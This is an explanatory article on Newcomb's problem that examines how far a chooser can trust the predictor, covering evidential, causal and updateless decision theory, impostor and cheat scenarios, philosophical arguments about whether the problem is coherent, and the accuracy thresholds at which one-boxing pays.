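# Trusting the predictor in Newcomb's problem: reliability, impostors and the choice

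## Newcomb's problem and what the chooser takes on trust

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A being with a strong record of predicting people's choices sets two boxes before a chooser. One box holds $1,000. The other, the opaque box, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside. The being has already predicted the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty otherwise. The chooser knows all of this except what the being predicted.

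The puzzle comes from William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", and Martin Gardner introduced it to general readers in his *Scientific American* column of July 1973. Nozick restated the problem and answered readers' letters in Gardner's 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. He suggested picturing the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the chooser's brain to check a theory of human psychology. Writers on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the later discussion took place, call the predictor Omega.

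Details of the problem vary between authors. Both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original, as Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). Later authors usually make the small box transparent, so that the chooser sees the $1,000 and need not take it on trust. Nozick also had the being leave the large box empty if it foresaw a choice by coin toss or another random event. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal drops this clause as unmotivated, since people commonly randomise in games and nobody would penalise a chooser for reasoning with logarithms.

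### One box or two

The possible payoffs are these:

| | Payoff from one-boxing | Payoff from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The being foresaw one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The being foresaw two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box depends on the being's skill at prediction. If the chooser takes both boxes, the being almost certainly foresaw it and left the opaque box empty, so the chooser gets only $1,000. If the chooser takes only the opaque box, the being almost certainly foresaw that and put $1,000,000 in it. The chooser should therefore take only the opaque box.

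The argument for taking both boxes leaves out the being's skill at prediction. The million is already in the opaque box or it is not, and the chooser cannot change that now. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. Either way, the chooser gets $1,000 more by taking both. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument because one act does better than the other in every possible state of the world. The probabilities of those states therefore seem not to matter.

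Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a solution, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Five proposed ways to cheat, and the other 17 rejected the conditions of the problem or the idea of such a predictor. Many one-boxers read the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick thought this was too simple, because a convinced two-boxer fully expects to leave with $1,000 and still believes that taking both boxes is right.

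Schmidtz and Wright trace the clash to how each side divides up the possibilities. Two-boxing dominates if they are divided by what the being predicted, as above, but neither choice dominates if they are divided by whether the being predicted correctly. In that case, two-boxing pays more if the being was wrong and one-boxing pays more if it was right, so the chooser needs to know how likely the being is to be right. A natural repair is to allow dominance reasoning only where the probabilities of the states stay the same whichever act one supposes. That would rule out dominance reasoning under the first division and settle the problem in favor of one-boxing.

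Nozick had considered this repair and abandoned it because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a leaning towards scholarship; T did not carry the gene. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because academics in his position are more likely to be sons of S. His choice of career is evidence about who his father is, but it has no influence on who his father is. On this view, dominance reasoning is justified when the act does not influence the state, even if the two are statistically correlated. Nozick cautioned, however, that a clear case does not by itself settle a hard case that resembles it, because whatever makes the hard case hard might also make it different.

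### Three theories of choice

Each of the two arguments has become attached to a general theory. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff given that the agent does it, where the expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected payoff. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) uses A for the act and U for the payoff (strictly, for its utility, or worth to the agent). In this notation, an EDT agent picks the act *a* that maximises E(U | A = *a*). A CDT agent picks the act that maximises E(U(*a*)), the expected payoff if an outside intervention set the act to *a* and left alone everything the act does not cause.

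In Newcomb's problem, the act does not cause the being's prediction, so a CDT agent uses the same probability of a full box for both acts. Whatever that probability is, two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher. An EDT agent uses a high probability of a full box for one-boxing and a low one for two-boxing, and so takes one box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the difference as one between efficacy (bringing about good results) and auspiciousness (merely being a sign of them).

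One-boxers object that CDT agents end up poorer. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem is an odd case in which someone has decided to reward irrationality. They can grant that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, and still hold that one-boxing is a mistake once the box is closed. Sjölander notes that decades of debate have produced no consensus. He also stresses a point that other authors often leave implicit, that both expectations belong to the agent's own model of the situation, which may not match reality. An agent with a false picture of the predictor can follow either theory correctly and lose money as a result.

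Wei Dai first set out a third theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent follows the best policy, a rule for what to do in each situation it might meet, and judges policies by its prior, the probabilities it held before its present observations. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts this with both older theories, in which the agent picks the best act by its present beliefs. In the standard Newcomb's problem a UDT agent takes one box, because a policy of one-boxing, judged beforehand, goes with a full box. UDT differs from EDT in cases such as counterfactual mugging, which LessWrong describes as a predictor asking for $100 after a coin lands tails, when it would have paid $10,000 on heads to anyone it predicted would pay. For a UDT agent, then, the important question about predictors is how probable each kind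 was before any of them turned up.

### Five things the chooser cannot check

All of this reasoning starts from a description of the predictor, and the chooser standing in front of the boxes has to accept most of that description on trust. It contains at least five separate claims:

1. The predictor is accurate: what it predicts usually matches what people go on to do.
2. It is accurate about this chooser, and not just about people in general.
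3. It settled the contents of the opaque box before the choice, and nobody can change them afterwards.
4. It follows the stated rule, with a million for foreseen one-boxing and nothing for foreseen two-boxing.
5. It tells the truth about itself and about the arrangement.

Neal gives a much longer list of conditions for a genuine Newcomb's problem, and several of them correspond to these. He requires a known success rate, which need only be slightly better than a coin toss for EDT and CDT to disagree. He also requires that nothing choosers know about themselves should change their estimate of how likely the predictor is to be right about them in particular, given the act they choose. One of his examples is a student who has just begun graduate work in philosophy after a career in military intelligence. A predictor might be right about 99 per cent of philosophy graduate students and still have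 no skill at predicting someone with that background.

Neal requires that the chooser have ample time to think after the contents of the boxes are fixed, because any deliberation before then could influence the prediction, and the two theories might no longer disagree. He therefore dismisses a proposal to build a predictor from brain recordings that reveal a decision some 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. That is too little time for the reasoning that the problem is about.

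Truthfulness is easy to confuse with accuracy because Omega has both by stipulation. MrHen's LessWrong post *My Fundamental Question About Omega* defines Omega as a perfect predictor that bears the chooser no malice and does not lie. A commenter, JGWeissman, objected to the no-malice condition, since Omega does harm in some thought experiments and its motives don't matter as long as the rules are exactly what it says they are. This seems right, and it shows how much the problem depends on Omega's honesty. A chooser might learn from a record of past games how often the predictor has been right, but usually has to take the predictor's word for what the rule is and when the money went in.

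The arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing depend on different claims. The argument for one-boxing assumes that the predictor is accurate about this chooser and follows the stated rule. It does not require the box to be filled before the choice, and one-boxing would look even better if the predictor filled it afterward. The dominance argument for two-boxing assumes little more than that the contents are already fixed, so it holds even if the predictor is unskilled or ignores its own rule. Schmidtz and Wright argue that someone who knows the choice has no causal effect on the opaque box should take both boxes, while someone who cannot rule out such an effect has reason to take only the opaque one.

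### Predictors, impostors, cheats and rivals

Because the claims are separate, they can fail separately, and the chooser may be facing any of several quite different figures.

| Figure | Example | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine predictor | A scientist scans the chooser's brain on Monday, correctly works out that the chooser will take one box, and locks the million inside before the choice on Tuesday. | Nothing |
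| Poor predictor | A palm reader sincerely tries to foresee each choice, fills the box as the rule requires, and does no better than guessing. | Accuracy, in general or about this chooser |
| Impostor | A swindler recites Omega's speech and leaves the opaque box empty for everyone. | Truthfulness, and with it the rule |
| Cheat | A conjuror watches which boxes the chooser reaches for and only then works a trapdoor under the opaque one. | Timing, and truthfulness about it |
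| Rival | A second predictor, as accurate as the first, puts the million in only for people it expects to take both boxes. | The rule |

For the chooser, these figures differ in how the choice is connected to the money. With a genuine predictor, facts about the chooser shape both the prediction and the later choice. With a poor predictor, the connection is of the same kind but weak, or absent if the predictor merely guesses. With a cheat, the choice itself causes what is in the box. With an impostor there is no connection, because the contents depend on the impostor's habits or budget and would have been the same whatever the chooser was going to do. With a rival, the connection is strong again but reversed, so the disposition to take one box, which Omega rewards, costs the chooser a million.

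A poor predictor differs from an impostor, even when both are useless as guides to the future. The palm reader believes in palmistry and tries to follow the rule. More practice or better instruments might turn a poor predictor into a genuine one. An impostor doesn't try to predict, or at least doesn't let any prediction affect the box. MrHen's post drew an everyday example from another commenter, Morendil. A man appears and says that he is Omega and that you will now give him $5. Most people would decline and conclude only that he was not Omega.

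Unlike the others, the rival need not deceive anybody. If it announces its reversed rule, the chooser has a different problem with an easy answer, since taking both boxes is then better on every count. The choice becomes difficult when the chooser does not know which of the two predictors filled the box. It can also be difficult when Omega is genuine but some other being elsewhere pays people for being disposed to turn Omega down. Everything Omega said is then true, but the problem also assumes, without stating it, that Omega's rule is the only one under which the chooser's disposition earns or loses money, and that assumption is false.

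Cheats are the hardest to tell from a real predictor, because someone who acts after the choice can match it every time without predicting anything. Another commenter on MrHen's post thought that the British stage performer Derren Brown could play Omega in a theatre and guess correctly night after night, and the commenter would one-box against him too. Whether such a performer is a genuine predictor or a cheat depends on whether the money goes into the box before or after the choice, which a theatre audience can't easily see.

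## Whether the chooser may doubt the description of the problem

Most people offered a million dollars by a stranger would think the stranger was much more likely to be a swindler than a reliable predictor like Omega. Philosophers disagree about whether the chooser in Newcomb's problem may have the same suspicion. Some hold that the problem stipulates what the predictor is like, so a chooser who doubts it is considering a different problem. Others think the doubt reveals a flaw in the problem itself.

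### Why a thought experiment fixes its facts

Philosophers fix the facts of a thought experiment to isolate one question. In Newcomb's problem, the question is whether people should choose by what their acts indicate or by what their acts cause. A chooser may sensibly suspect that the predictor is a swindler who leaves the opaque box empty for everyone, but that suspicion is irrelevant to the question. If the chooser acts on it, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, and the case can no longer be used to compare them.

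One participant in an online discussion of the problem thought the answer depended on how Omega made its predictions. If Omega went by the colour of people's shoes and had merely been lucky 100 times, the chooser should take both boxes. If it ran a perfect simulation of the chooser, the chooser should take one. A second participant found this bizarre, and compared it to saying that whether Sam ought to shoot and kill a passer-by depends on the make of the gun. This participant granted that someone told only of 100 correct predictions should take seriously the possibility that there had been far more trials and somebody had picked out the successes. In real life that suspicion, like the suspicion that Omega is lying, might well lead to the best choice. But the participant argued that the problem assumes the chooser knows the success rate, and that people who cannot assume this cannot engage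 with it.

Authors differ in what they ask the reader to assume. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) stipulated the chooser's belief that the predictor is reliable and only sketched the evidence for it. He asked readers to imagine a being in whose powers of prediction they have "enormous confidence". The being has often predicted the reader's own choices, never wrongly as far as the reader knows, and has often been right about other people in the same situation. Nozick added that "one might tell a longer story", but gave no further details.

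Neal stipulates that participants have evidence they consider strong enough to let them ignore, while they deliberate, any chance of being mistaken about the set-up or the predictor's success rate. They can ignore this chance without being certain that they are right. Neal declines to discuss a perfect predictor, partly because he finds it hard to see how a participant could be absolutely certain of facing one. He also allows participants' probabilities to differ slightly from the stated success rate, so they need only a realistic degree of knowledge.

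An author can rule out challenges to the chooser's trust in the predictor inside the case by stipulating that trust, but this doesn't show that a sensible person could ever come to have it. Several sceptics doubt that anyone can tell the longer story Nozick mentions about how the chooser came to trust the predictor.

### Whether anyone can tell the longer story

Mackie (1977) argued in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* that the situation in Newcomb's problem "simply cannot occur", because no conceivable situation satisfies the whole of the intended description. The description combines a predictor who is hardly ever wrong, boxes whose contents the choice cannot affect, and a player with a real choice to make. Explanations of the predictor's success tend to conflict with one of these conditions. If the choice causes the earlier prediction, it does affect the contents. If the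 player's existing character determines the choice, Mackie regarded the question of what to do as idle, although he softened this for cases where character leaves some latitude.

An argument of this kind needs a complete list of explanations, and the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, a fellow sceptic, was not convinced that Mackie had one. The charge of idleness also seems hasty, because even if my character ensures that I will think the matter through and act on my conclusion, I still have to do the thinking. Neal replies that the seer need not be nearly infallible. EDT and CDT can disagree about what to choose even when the predictor has quite modest skill, which calls for no exotic explanation. Neal is closer to Mackie on nearly perfect predictors. He thinks that only a simulation of the chooser's thoughts could achieve such accuracy, and he admits that some people will see this as violating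 the conditions of the problem.

Bermúdez raised a narrower objection that is harder to answer in "Does Newcomb's Problem Actually Exist?", the first chapter of Ahmed's collection *Newcomb's Problem* (2018). He set five conditions for a Newcomb problem. Three cover the familiar payoffs and the conflict between EDT and CDT. The other two, which are hard to meet together, require that the choice have no causal effect on the prediction and that the probability of the prediction depend on the choice.

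Bermúdez relied on the tickle defence, an argument philosophers usually illustrate with smoking. In the example, smoking is harmless, but one gene causes both lung disease and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking therefore seems to be evidence of having the gene. But the gene makes people smoke only by giving them the urge, so a person who feels the urge already has that evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. Gallow gives the argument's general form in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the collection. Bermúdez thinks that in realistic cases, choosers can gather all the readily available information about the prediction before they decide. The act then gives them no new information about it, so Pr(S | A) = Pr(S) for every prediction S and act A. EDT's probabilities become the same as CDT's, and both theories recommend taking both boxes.

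Bermúdez therefore challenged his opponents to describe a decision problem in full and to explain convincingly how a rational chooser could come to have the probabilities it requires. Gallow mentions two everyday candidates. People who vote gain evidence that others like them are voting too, although one vote will almost certainly not decide the result. Calvinists who resist temptation gain evidence that God has already chosen them for heaven, and they face this decision because they believe their theology, even if it is false. Bermúdez accepts that people face such choices but denies that they are Newcomb problems. He doubted that people generally treat their own vote as a sign of how others will vote. In a 1992 Canadian referendum, students who planned to vote Yes did expect a larger Yes vote than other students did, but he suggested that they might have planned to vote Yes because they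 hoped to join the winning side.

His argument also assumes a very self-aware chooser. Spencer, in a review also titled *Newcomb's Problem*, describes the thesis as a claim about ideal agents. Bermúdez defended the idealisation by arguing that choosers must know their own probabilities and preferences to feel the conflict between the two theories. A philosophy blogger disputes this in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, arguing that decision theory requires agents to choose the act with the highest expected utility by their own beliefs and desires, and that they might do so without knowing what those beliefs and desires are.

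The same blogger describes a case without a superhuman being. You have just swallowed a pill that, an experimenter tells you, stops you forming memories for a few minutes. You may take an opaque box, or that box and $10, and the money goes to charity. The experimenter says that you took the same pill and faced the same choice yesterday. If you took only the opaque box then, it holds $1,000 today; otherwise it is empty. You have seen the experimenter correctly predict other people's choices many times. The blogger thinks that many people would be more than 80 per cent confident that the story was true. The tickle defence seems weaker here because, until you choose, your reasoning today can be evidence of how yesterday's reasoning ended. However, the blogger adds that the other subjects could be paid actors. An experimenter could therefore deliberately give the chooser a reasonable but false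 belief in the predictor.

Neal offers his own scenarios in answer to Bermúdez's challenge. His predictor sorts people into categories and predicts their choices from how others in the same category have chosen before. This requires money and lax ethical standards but no new technology. He argues that participants could rationally hold the required probabilities, provided they have no reason to think they are exceptions. If he is right, Newcomb problems with moderately good predictors are possible, and Mackie's impossibility claim does not extend to them. This gives little support to one-boxing, since Neal thinks participants in these scenarios should take both boxes.

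The blog post *against newcomb* (2025) makes the stronger claim that people who believe they are facing Newcomb's problem are irrational and should revise the belief. It starts from the philosopher Terence Horgan's requirement that choosers know, without relying on any evidence about which act they will perform, that they will probably act as predicted. The blogger replies that such knowledge would need a mechanism linking the prediction to the act. If the mechanism works regardless of what the chooser thinks, there is no decision to make. If deliberation can still change the outcome, the chooser cannot know in advance that the prediction will match. The second half of this dilemma is unconvincing. A friend who knows how I reason may predict where my deliberation will end, and I may trust that friend's record without knowing either the prediction or my decision.

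### Whether the description makes sense

A more radical group of philosophers thinks Newcomb's problem is ill-formed and so has no right answer. In their view, even a chooser who trusts the predictor completely has no coherent question to answer. *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (Slezak 2006) lists Roy Sorensen, Graham Priest, Maitzen and Wilson, and Slezak himself as holders of this "no box" view. Richard Jeffrey, whose work is the main source of EDT, joined them late in life. In his last book, published in 2004 after his death, he renounced his earlier view that Newcomb problems are genuine decision problems and compared them to Escher's staircase, where a person can climb without a break and arrive back at the start.

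Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, try to show where the description fails. Someone who sees the boxes and has no belief that the contents depend on a prediction should obviously take both. Newcomb's problem therefore requires the chooser to believe that the being has predicted how many boxes the chooser will take in certain circumstances. In those circumstances, the chooser must have that very belief. A full statement of the prediction thus has to mention the belief, a full statement of the belief has to mention the prediction, and so on forever. Maitzen and Wilson argue that stopping the series at any point makes two-boxing trivially correct again. They conclude that nobody can understand the problem, because its description would be infinitely long.

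The weak step in Maitzen and Wilson's argument is the demand to spell out the circumstances. A chooser can simply refer to the occasion, as in "the being predicted how many boxes I will carry out of this room today." A footballer taking a penalty can wonder which way the goalkeeper expects the shot to go without first listing what each of them believes about the other's beliefs. Maitzen and Wilson accept that similar reasoning also makes the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma incomprehensible. In this game, two people separately decide whether to cooperate or to betray each other. Students seem to understand it in a few minutes, which looks like a reason to reject the argument.

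They also put the regress in terms of probabilities. The probability of a full box given one-boxing is undefined unless one-boxing has a probability above zero. They say a rational chooser will give one-boxing a probability of zero unless she already accepts that the conditional probability is high, which she cannot do while it is undefined. But someone who has not yet worked out which choice is rational has no reason to give either choice a probability of zero.

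Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks that Maitzen and Wilson found a real circularity but misdescribed it. He compares it to the Liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which causes trouble because people do understand it. He treats the predictor as a kind of mirror, so that choosers are playing a game against themselves. He reduces this to two statements: I choose the opposite of what the predictor predicts, and the predictor predicts what I choose. Together they imply that I choose the opposite of what I choose.

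These two statements are inconsistent, but the first is not part of Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers would be delighted if the being had wrongly predicted one box, but they take both boxes whatever it predicted, not to defy the prediction. Slezak also claims that an experimenter could present exactly the same choice in a laboratory, using the brain recordings that Neal dismissed as too late. That claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that the choice is incoherent. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, argues that the problem is legitimate, against Slezak, Priest, and Maitzen and Wilson.

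Slezak is unusually strict about keeping to the problem as stipulated. The philosopher Phyllis McKay had suggested that the predictor's remarkable record might lead a chooser to suspect clever cheating, and Slezak objected that she was "not at liberty to re-tell the story". He wants the link between choice and box to stay as mysterious as it is in the story. On his own account, the problem then has no answer, which is awkward for anyone who hoped that fixing the facts would isolate a question about rational choice.

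### How likely such a being is

In *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*, the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2016) considers the chance of ever meeting such a being. If it were as high as one in ten, he says, he would cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the expected gain would be 0.1 × $999,000, or nearly $100,000. But he would happily bet against the being's existence at a million to one, and at those odds the expected gain is about one dollar, hardly enough to justify any change of character. He adds that a being who rewards greed is just as likely as one who punishes it. He therefore will not cultivate the disposition, and if Newcomb's being does appear, he will admit that he bet wrong, take both boxes and hope for the best.

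Several readers objected that Quiggin had evaded the problem. William Berry answered that the being exists by stipulation, whatever Quiggin thinks. Another commenter, Gabriel, proposed replacing the being with an ordinary human who reads subtle psychological clues. Gabriel also offered a fair test for this kind of criticism. Critics must show that the imaginary element distorts reality so badly that the case no longer bears on our world, not just that the element is imaginary.

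But the stipulation was weaker than these readers supposed. Quiggin was responding to a version in *The Guardian*, and a commenter called Ethan pointed out that this version stipulated only that the chooser had investigated and had found no errors and no explanation for the being's ability. A chooser could therefore accept every fact in the puzzle and still doubt that the predictor was genuine. Ethan thought it more likely that the investigation had missed an elaborate scam than that his beliefs about time and choice were wrong.

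Quiggin's own argument does not involve that doubt. He puts the odds against such a being at a million to one, but those are the odds before anyone has met one. He cannot use them to decide how far to trust a being that turns up with a long record of success. When he imagines it turning up, he concedes that it is real and still takes both boxes. The being's improbability therefore explains why he did not prepare for it, but does not justify his choice once he is in front of the boxes.

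### Certainty about a predictor, and policy without it

Quiggin and his critics were answering different questions. The critics asked what a chooser should do if certain that the predictor is genuine. The frequency of fraud does not affect the answer, which may help to decide between EDT and CDT. Quiggin asked how to prepare for a world in which genuine predictors are extremely rare, if they exist at all.

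People who must judge for themselves whether a predictor is genuine need a policy that covers all the cases they cannot tell apart. If a swindler gives Omega's speech and shows what looks like Omega's record, the chooser will treat the two alike. Trusting them is then worthwhile only if the gains from meeting Omega outweigh the losses to swindlers, which depends on how common each is and how good the imitations are. A committed one-boxer can therefore turn down a stranger who offers two boxes and a plausible story without being inconsistent.

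## What reliability means and how much of it the choice needs

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor's reliability is the probability that its prediction is right given the act the chooser performs. Because there are two possible acts, reliability takes two numbers. Let r1 be the probability that the predictor predicted one-boxing, given that the chooser takes one box. Let r2 be the probability that it predicted two-boxing, given that the chooser takes both. These can differ, since a cautious predictor who says "two boxes" whenever in doubt will have a high r2 and a low r1.

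### The threshold for evidential decision theory

Write M for the prize in the opaque box and K for the sure sum in the other one. A one-boxer gets M if the predictor was right, which has probability r1, and otherwise gets nothing. A two-boxer always gets K, and gets M as well if the predictor was wrong, which has probability 1 − r2. EDT therefore compares these expected payoffs:

- One box: r1 × M
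- Both boxes: K + (1 − r2) × M

The first is larger than the second when

r1 + r2 − 1 > K/M.

The left side is the probability of a full box given one-boxing, r1, minus the probability of a full box given two-boxing, 1 − r2. This difference is a natural measure of the predictor's skill. Someone who predicts by tossing a coin has r1 = r2 = 0.5 and a skill of zero. EDT recommends one-boxing when the skill multiplied by the prize exceeds the sure sum.

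If the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of chooser, with r1 = r2 = r, the condition becomes r > 1/2 + K/2M. The threshold then depends only on how many times larger the prize is than the sure sum:

| Prize divided by sure sum | Accuracy above which EDT takes one box |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the standard sums) | 0.5005 |
| 100 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.75 |

With the standard sums, taking one box has the higher expected payoff even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Many readers of Gardner's column worked out the threshold, 0.5005, and said they would take one box at or above it.

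Schmidtz and Wright use an accuracy of 90 per cent to put a number on Nozick's "enormous confidence". One-boxing then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. Two-boxing has an expected payoff of $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $101,000.

Because only the sum of r1 and r2 matters, a predictor can fail to recognise most choosers of one kind and still be reliable enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Suppose it recognises every one-boxer but only two in every thousand two-boxers. Its skill is 1 + 0.002 − 1 = 0.002, twice the required 0.001. The expected payoff is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $999,000 for two-boxing, so EDT recommends one box, although nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,001,000.

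These thresholds assume that each extra dollar is worth as much to the chooser as the last. Nozick pointed out in his reply to Gardner's readers that the cutoff would otherwise be different. For a chooser who needs $1,000 for urgent medicine, that $1,000 might be worth half as much as a million, and a further $1,000 on top of a million might be worth nothing. If a million has a value of 1, one-boxing has an expected value of r and two-boxing has an expected value of r/2 + (1 − r). EDT then recommends one-boxing only if r is above two-thirds.

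William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers differ only in how they value money. Nozick answered that if Riker were right, people who disagree about Newcomb's problem would also make different choices in ordinary gambles, and they need not.

### Why causal decision theory has no threshold

A CDT agent, by contrast, uses the same probability p of a full box for both acts. Two-boxing is worth K more whatever p is, so CDT recommends it whether the predictor is perfect, guessing or always wrong.

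Reliability does affect how much a CDT agent expects to win. Suppose the predictor is 90 per cent accurate and the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two. Then p, her probability that the opaque box contains $1,000,000, is 0.5, and she values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. Once she is sure that she will take both boxes, p falls to 0.1 and the values fall to $100,000 and $101,000. EDT also values two-boxing at $101,000. She still takes both boxes, because she thinks that leaving the $1,000 would only make her poorer.

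One-boxers often treat the comparison between $900,000 and $101,000 as decisive. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, replies that this begs the question, because those figures are EDT's measure of an act's value, and defenders of CDT deny that rational people maximise it. Wells compares a game in which an observer fills the opaque box for people judged to have blue eyes. If a blue-eyed player always takes one box and a green-eyed player always takes both, the blue-eyed player gets far richer, but only because the observer favours blue eyes, and she would have made another $1,000 each time by taking both.

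The comparison explains how one-boxers could be richer without being wiser, but it does not show that the same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Players know the colour of their own eyes before they choose, so they learn nothing new about the box from their choice. In Newcomb's problem, even the person choosing is supposed to learn something about the box from the choice.

### A high success rate without any skill

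People usually describe a predictor by a single figure, as in "it is right 99 per cent of the time". Levi (1978) argued in *Newcomb's many problems*, first published in 1975, that such a description leaves the solution indeterminate. The overall success rate is an average of r1 and r2, weighted by how many people take one box and how many take both, so it can be high even when one of them is very low.

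Suppose that 99 per cent of people take both boxes. A predictor who says "two boxes" every time, without looking at anybody, is right 99 per cent of the time. But r2 is 1 and r1 is 0, so r1 + r2 = 1 and the predictor has no skill. The opaque box is always empty, so one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000. Under both EDT and CDT, the chooser should take both boxes.

The same trick works when the prediction is always "one box". Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) reports that Gardner's mail favoured one box by 5 to 2. Someone who predicted "one box" for all of those readers would be right about 71 per cent of the time, and every reader would find a million in the opaque box. EDT would again recommend taking both.

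A success rate therefore means little until one compares it with the rate anybody could get by always naming the more popular choice. A predictor with no skill cannot beat that rate. If choosers divide evenly, as Nozick found his friends and students nearly did, that rate is 50 per cent. The overall success rate is then the plain average of r1 and r2, so the threshold of 0.5005 applies to it too.

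A success rate can also describe the predictions instead of the choosers. Schmidtz and Wright credit Levi with the point that "right 90 per cent of the time" might naturally mean that, of the people predicted to take one box, 90 per cent do so. This is the probability of the act given the prediction, whereas r1 is the probability of the prediction given the act, and neither fixes the other. Here is a case with 100,000 choosers in which each kind of prediction comes true exactly 90 per cent of the time:

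| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor said "one box" | 9 | 1 |
| Predictor said "two boxes" | 9,999 | 89,991 |

Of the 10,008 people who took one box, only 9 found the million, so r1 is less than one in a thousand. One-boxers averaged about $899 and two-boxers about $1,011. If a chooser heard that this predictor's forecasts come true nine times in ten and put 0.9 into EDT's formula, they would expect $900,000 from taking one box, but with the correct probabilities EDT recommends taking both.

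Neal thinks the ambiguity is easy to remove. He requires the predictor to be equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two, so the figure measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each way. This is a reasonable way to state the problem, but it does not help a chooser who has been told only a success rate and must find out what that rate measures before using it.

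Even the correct r1 and r2 for people in general may be wrong for a chooser with private information. Neal imagines that everyone chooses by a lottery, with half having an 80 per cent chance of taking one box and the other half a 20 per cent chance. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart, and predicts each person's more likely choice, has r1 = r2 = 0.8. But a woman who has settled on the 80 per cent lottery can infer that the predictor said "one box" and that her box is therefore full. The prediction is certain to be right if her lottery gives one box and wrong if it gives two, so her own r1 is 1 and her r2 is 0. She learns nothing about the money from the lottery's result.

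### Wolpert and Benford's two games

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), David Wolpert of NASA and the physicist Gregory Benford, who had worked with Newcomb, argue that the story does not specify which probabilities the chooser controls and which the predictor controls. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist, and claim that the two are playing different games.

In Fearful's game, the predictor fixes the accuracies r1 and r2, and the chooser sets only the probability that she takes one box. If the accuracies are high enough, she does best to take one box with certainty. In Realist's game, the predictor fixes the probability that the box is full, and the chooser decides independently of the prediction, so she does best to take both boxes. Both players correctly maximise expected payoff, so Wolpert and Benford see no conflict between that principle and dominance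 reasoning.

They also prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose that r1 and r2 are both 0.9 and that the chooser takes one box half the time. Then she takes one box 90 per cent of the time when the predictor expected her to, and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. So her choice is not independent of the prediction, but Realist's game requires it to be. It could be independent only if she were certain to take one box or certain to take both. Conversely, if she takes both boxes three-quarters of the time whatever the prediction was, no predictor can be right about her every time.

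*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* concludes that accuracy is irrelevant and that perfect prediction is a red herring, because the clash between the two games arises at almost any level of accuracy. This is true only of the clash. Accuracy still matters to Fearful's decision, and a revised version of the paper, with the same title, recommends one-boxing in Fearful's game only if the prediction algorithm is accurate enough.

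Neal objects that Realist's game is not a reading of Newcomb's problem, because the problem by definition has a predictor with some skill, and a predictor has no skill if the choice is statistically independent of the prediction. A two-boxer also doesn't need that independence. A prediction can be correlated with a choice without being caused by it, and a two-boxer who follows CDT can accept that the correlation exists while leaving it out of the calculation.

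Neal seems to be right about this. The CDT agent in the earlier example accepted that the predictor was 90 per cent accurate, lowered her estimate of p when she became sure of taking both boxes, and took both. She was playing neither of Wolpert and Benford's games. Their proof does count against a careless form of the two-box argument, which says that because the chooser is free, her choice cannot be connected to what the predictor expected, but anyone who accepts that the predictor is skilled already rejects that claim.

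### How accurate the predictor should be

In his 1969 paper, Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right with a probability of only 0.6, and he called it crucial to the puzzle that the predictor be almost certain to be correct. Under EDT, however, one-boxing is still the better choice at 0.6, with an expected payoff of $600,000 compared with $401,000 for two-boxing.

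Neal, a two-boxer, thinks that Nozick misjudged people and that many would take one box at an accuracy of 0.6. Neither offers survey evidence. Later authors have settled for less than near-certainty. Neal cites several who set the accuracy at 90 per cent, and notes that Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, calls such a predictor "highly accurate". Ahmed and Huw Price use 95 per cent when they argue that one-boxers get a better average return. Neal observes that the argument would work equally well at 51 per cent, where one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000.

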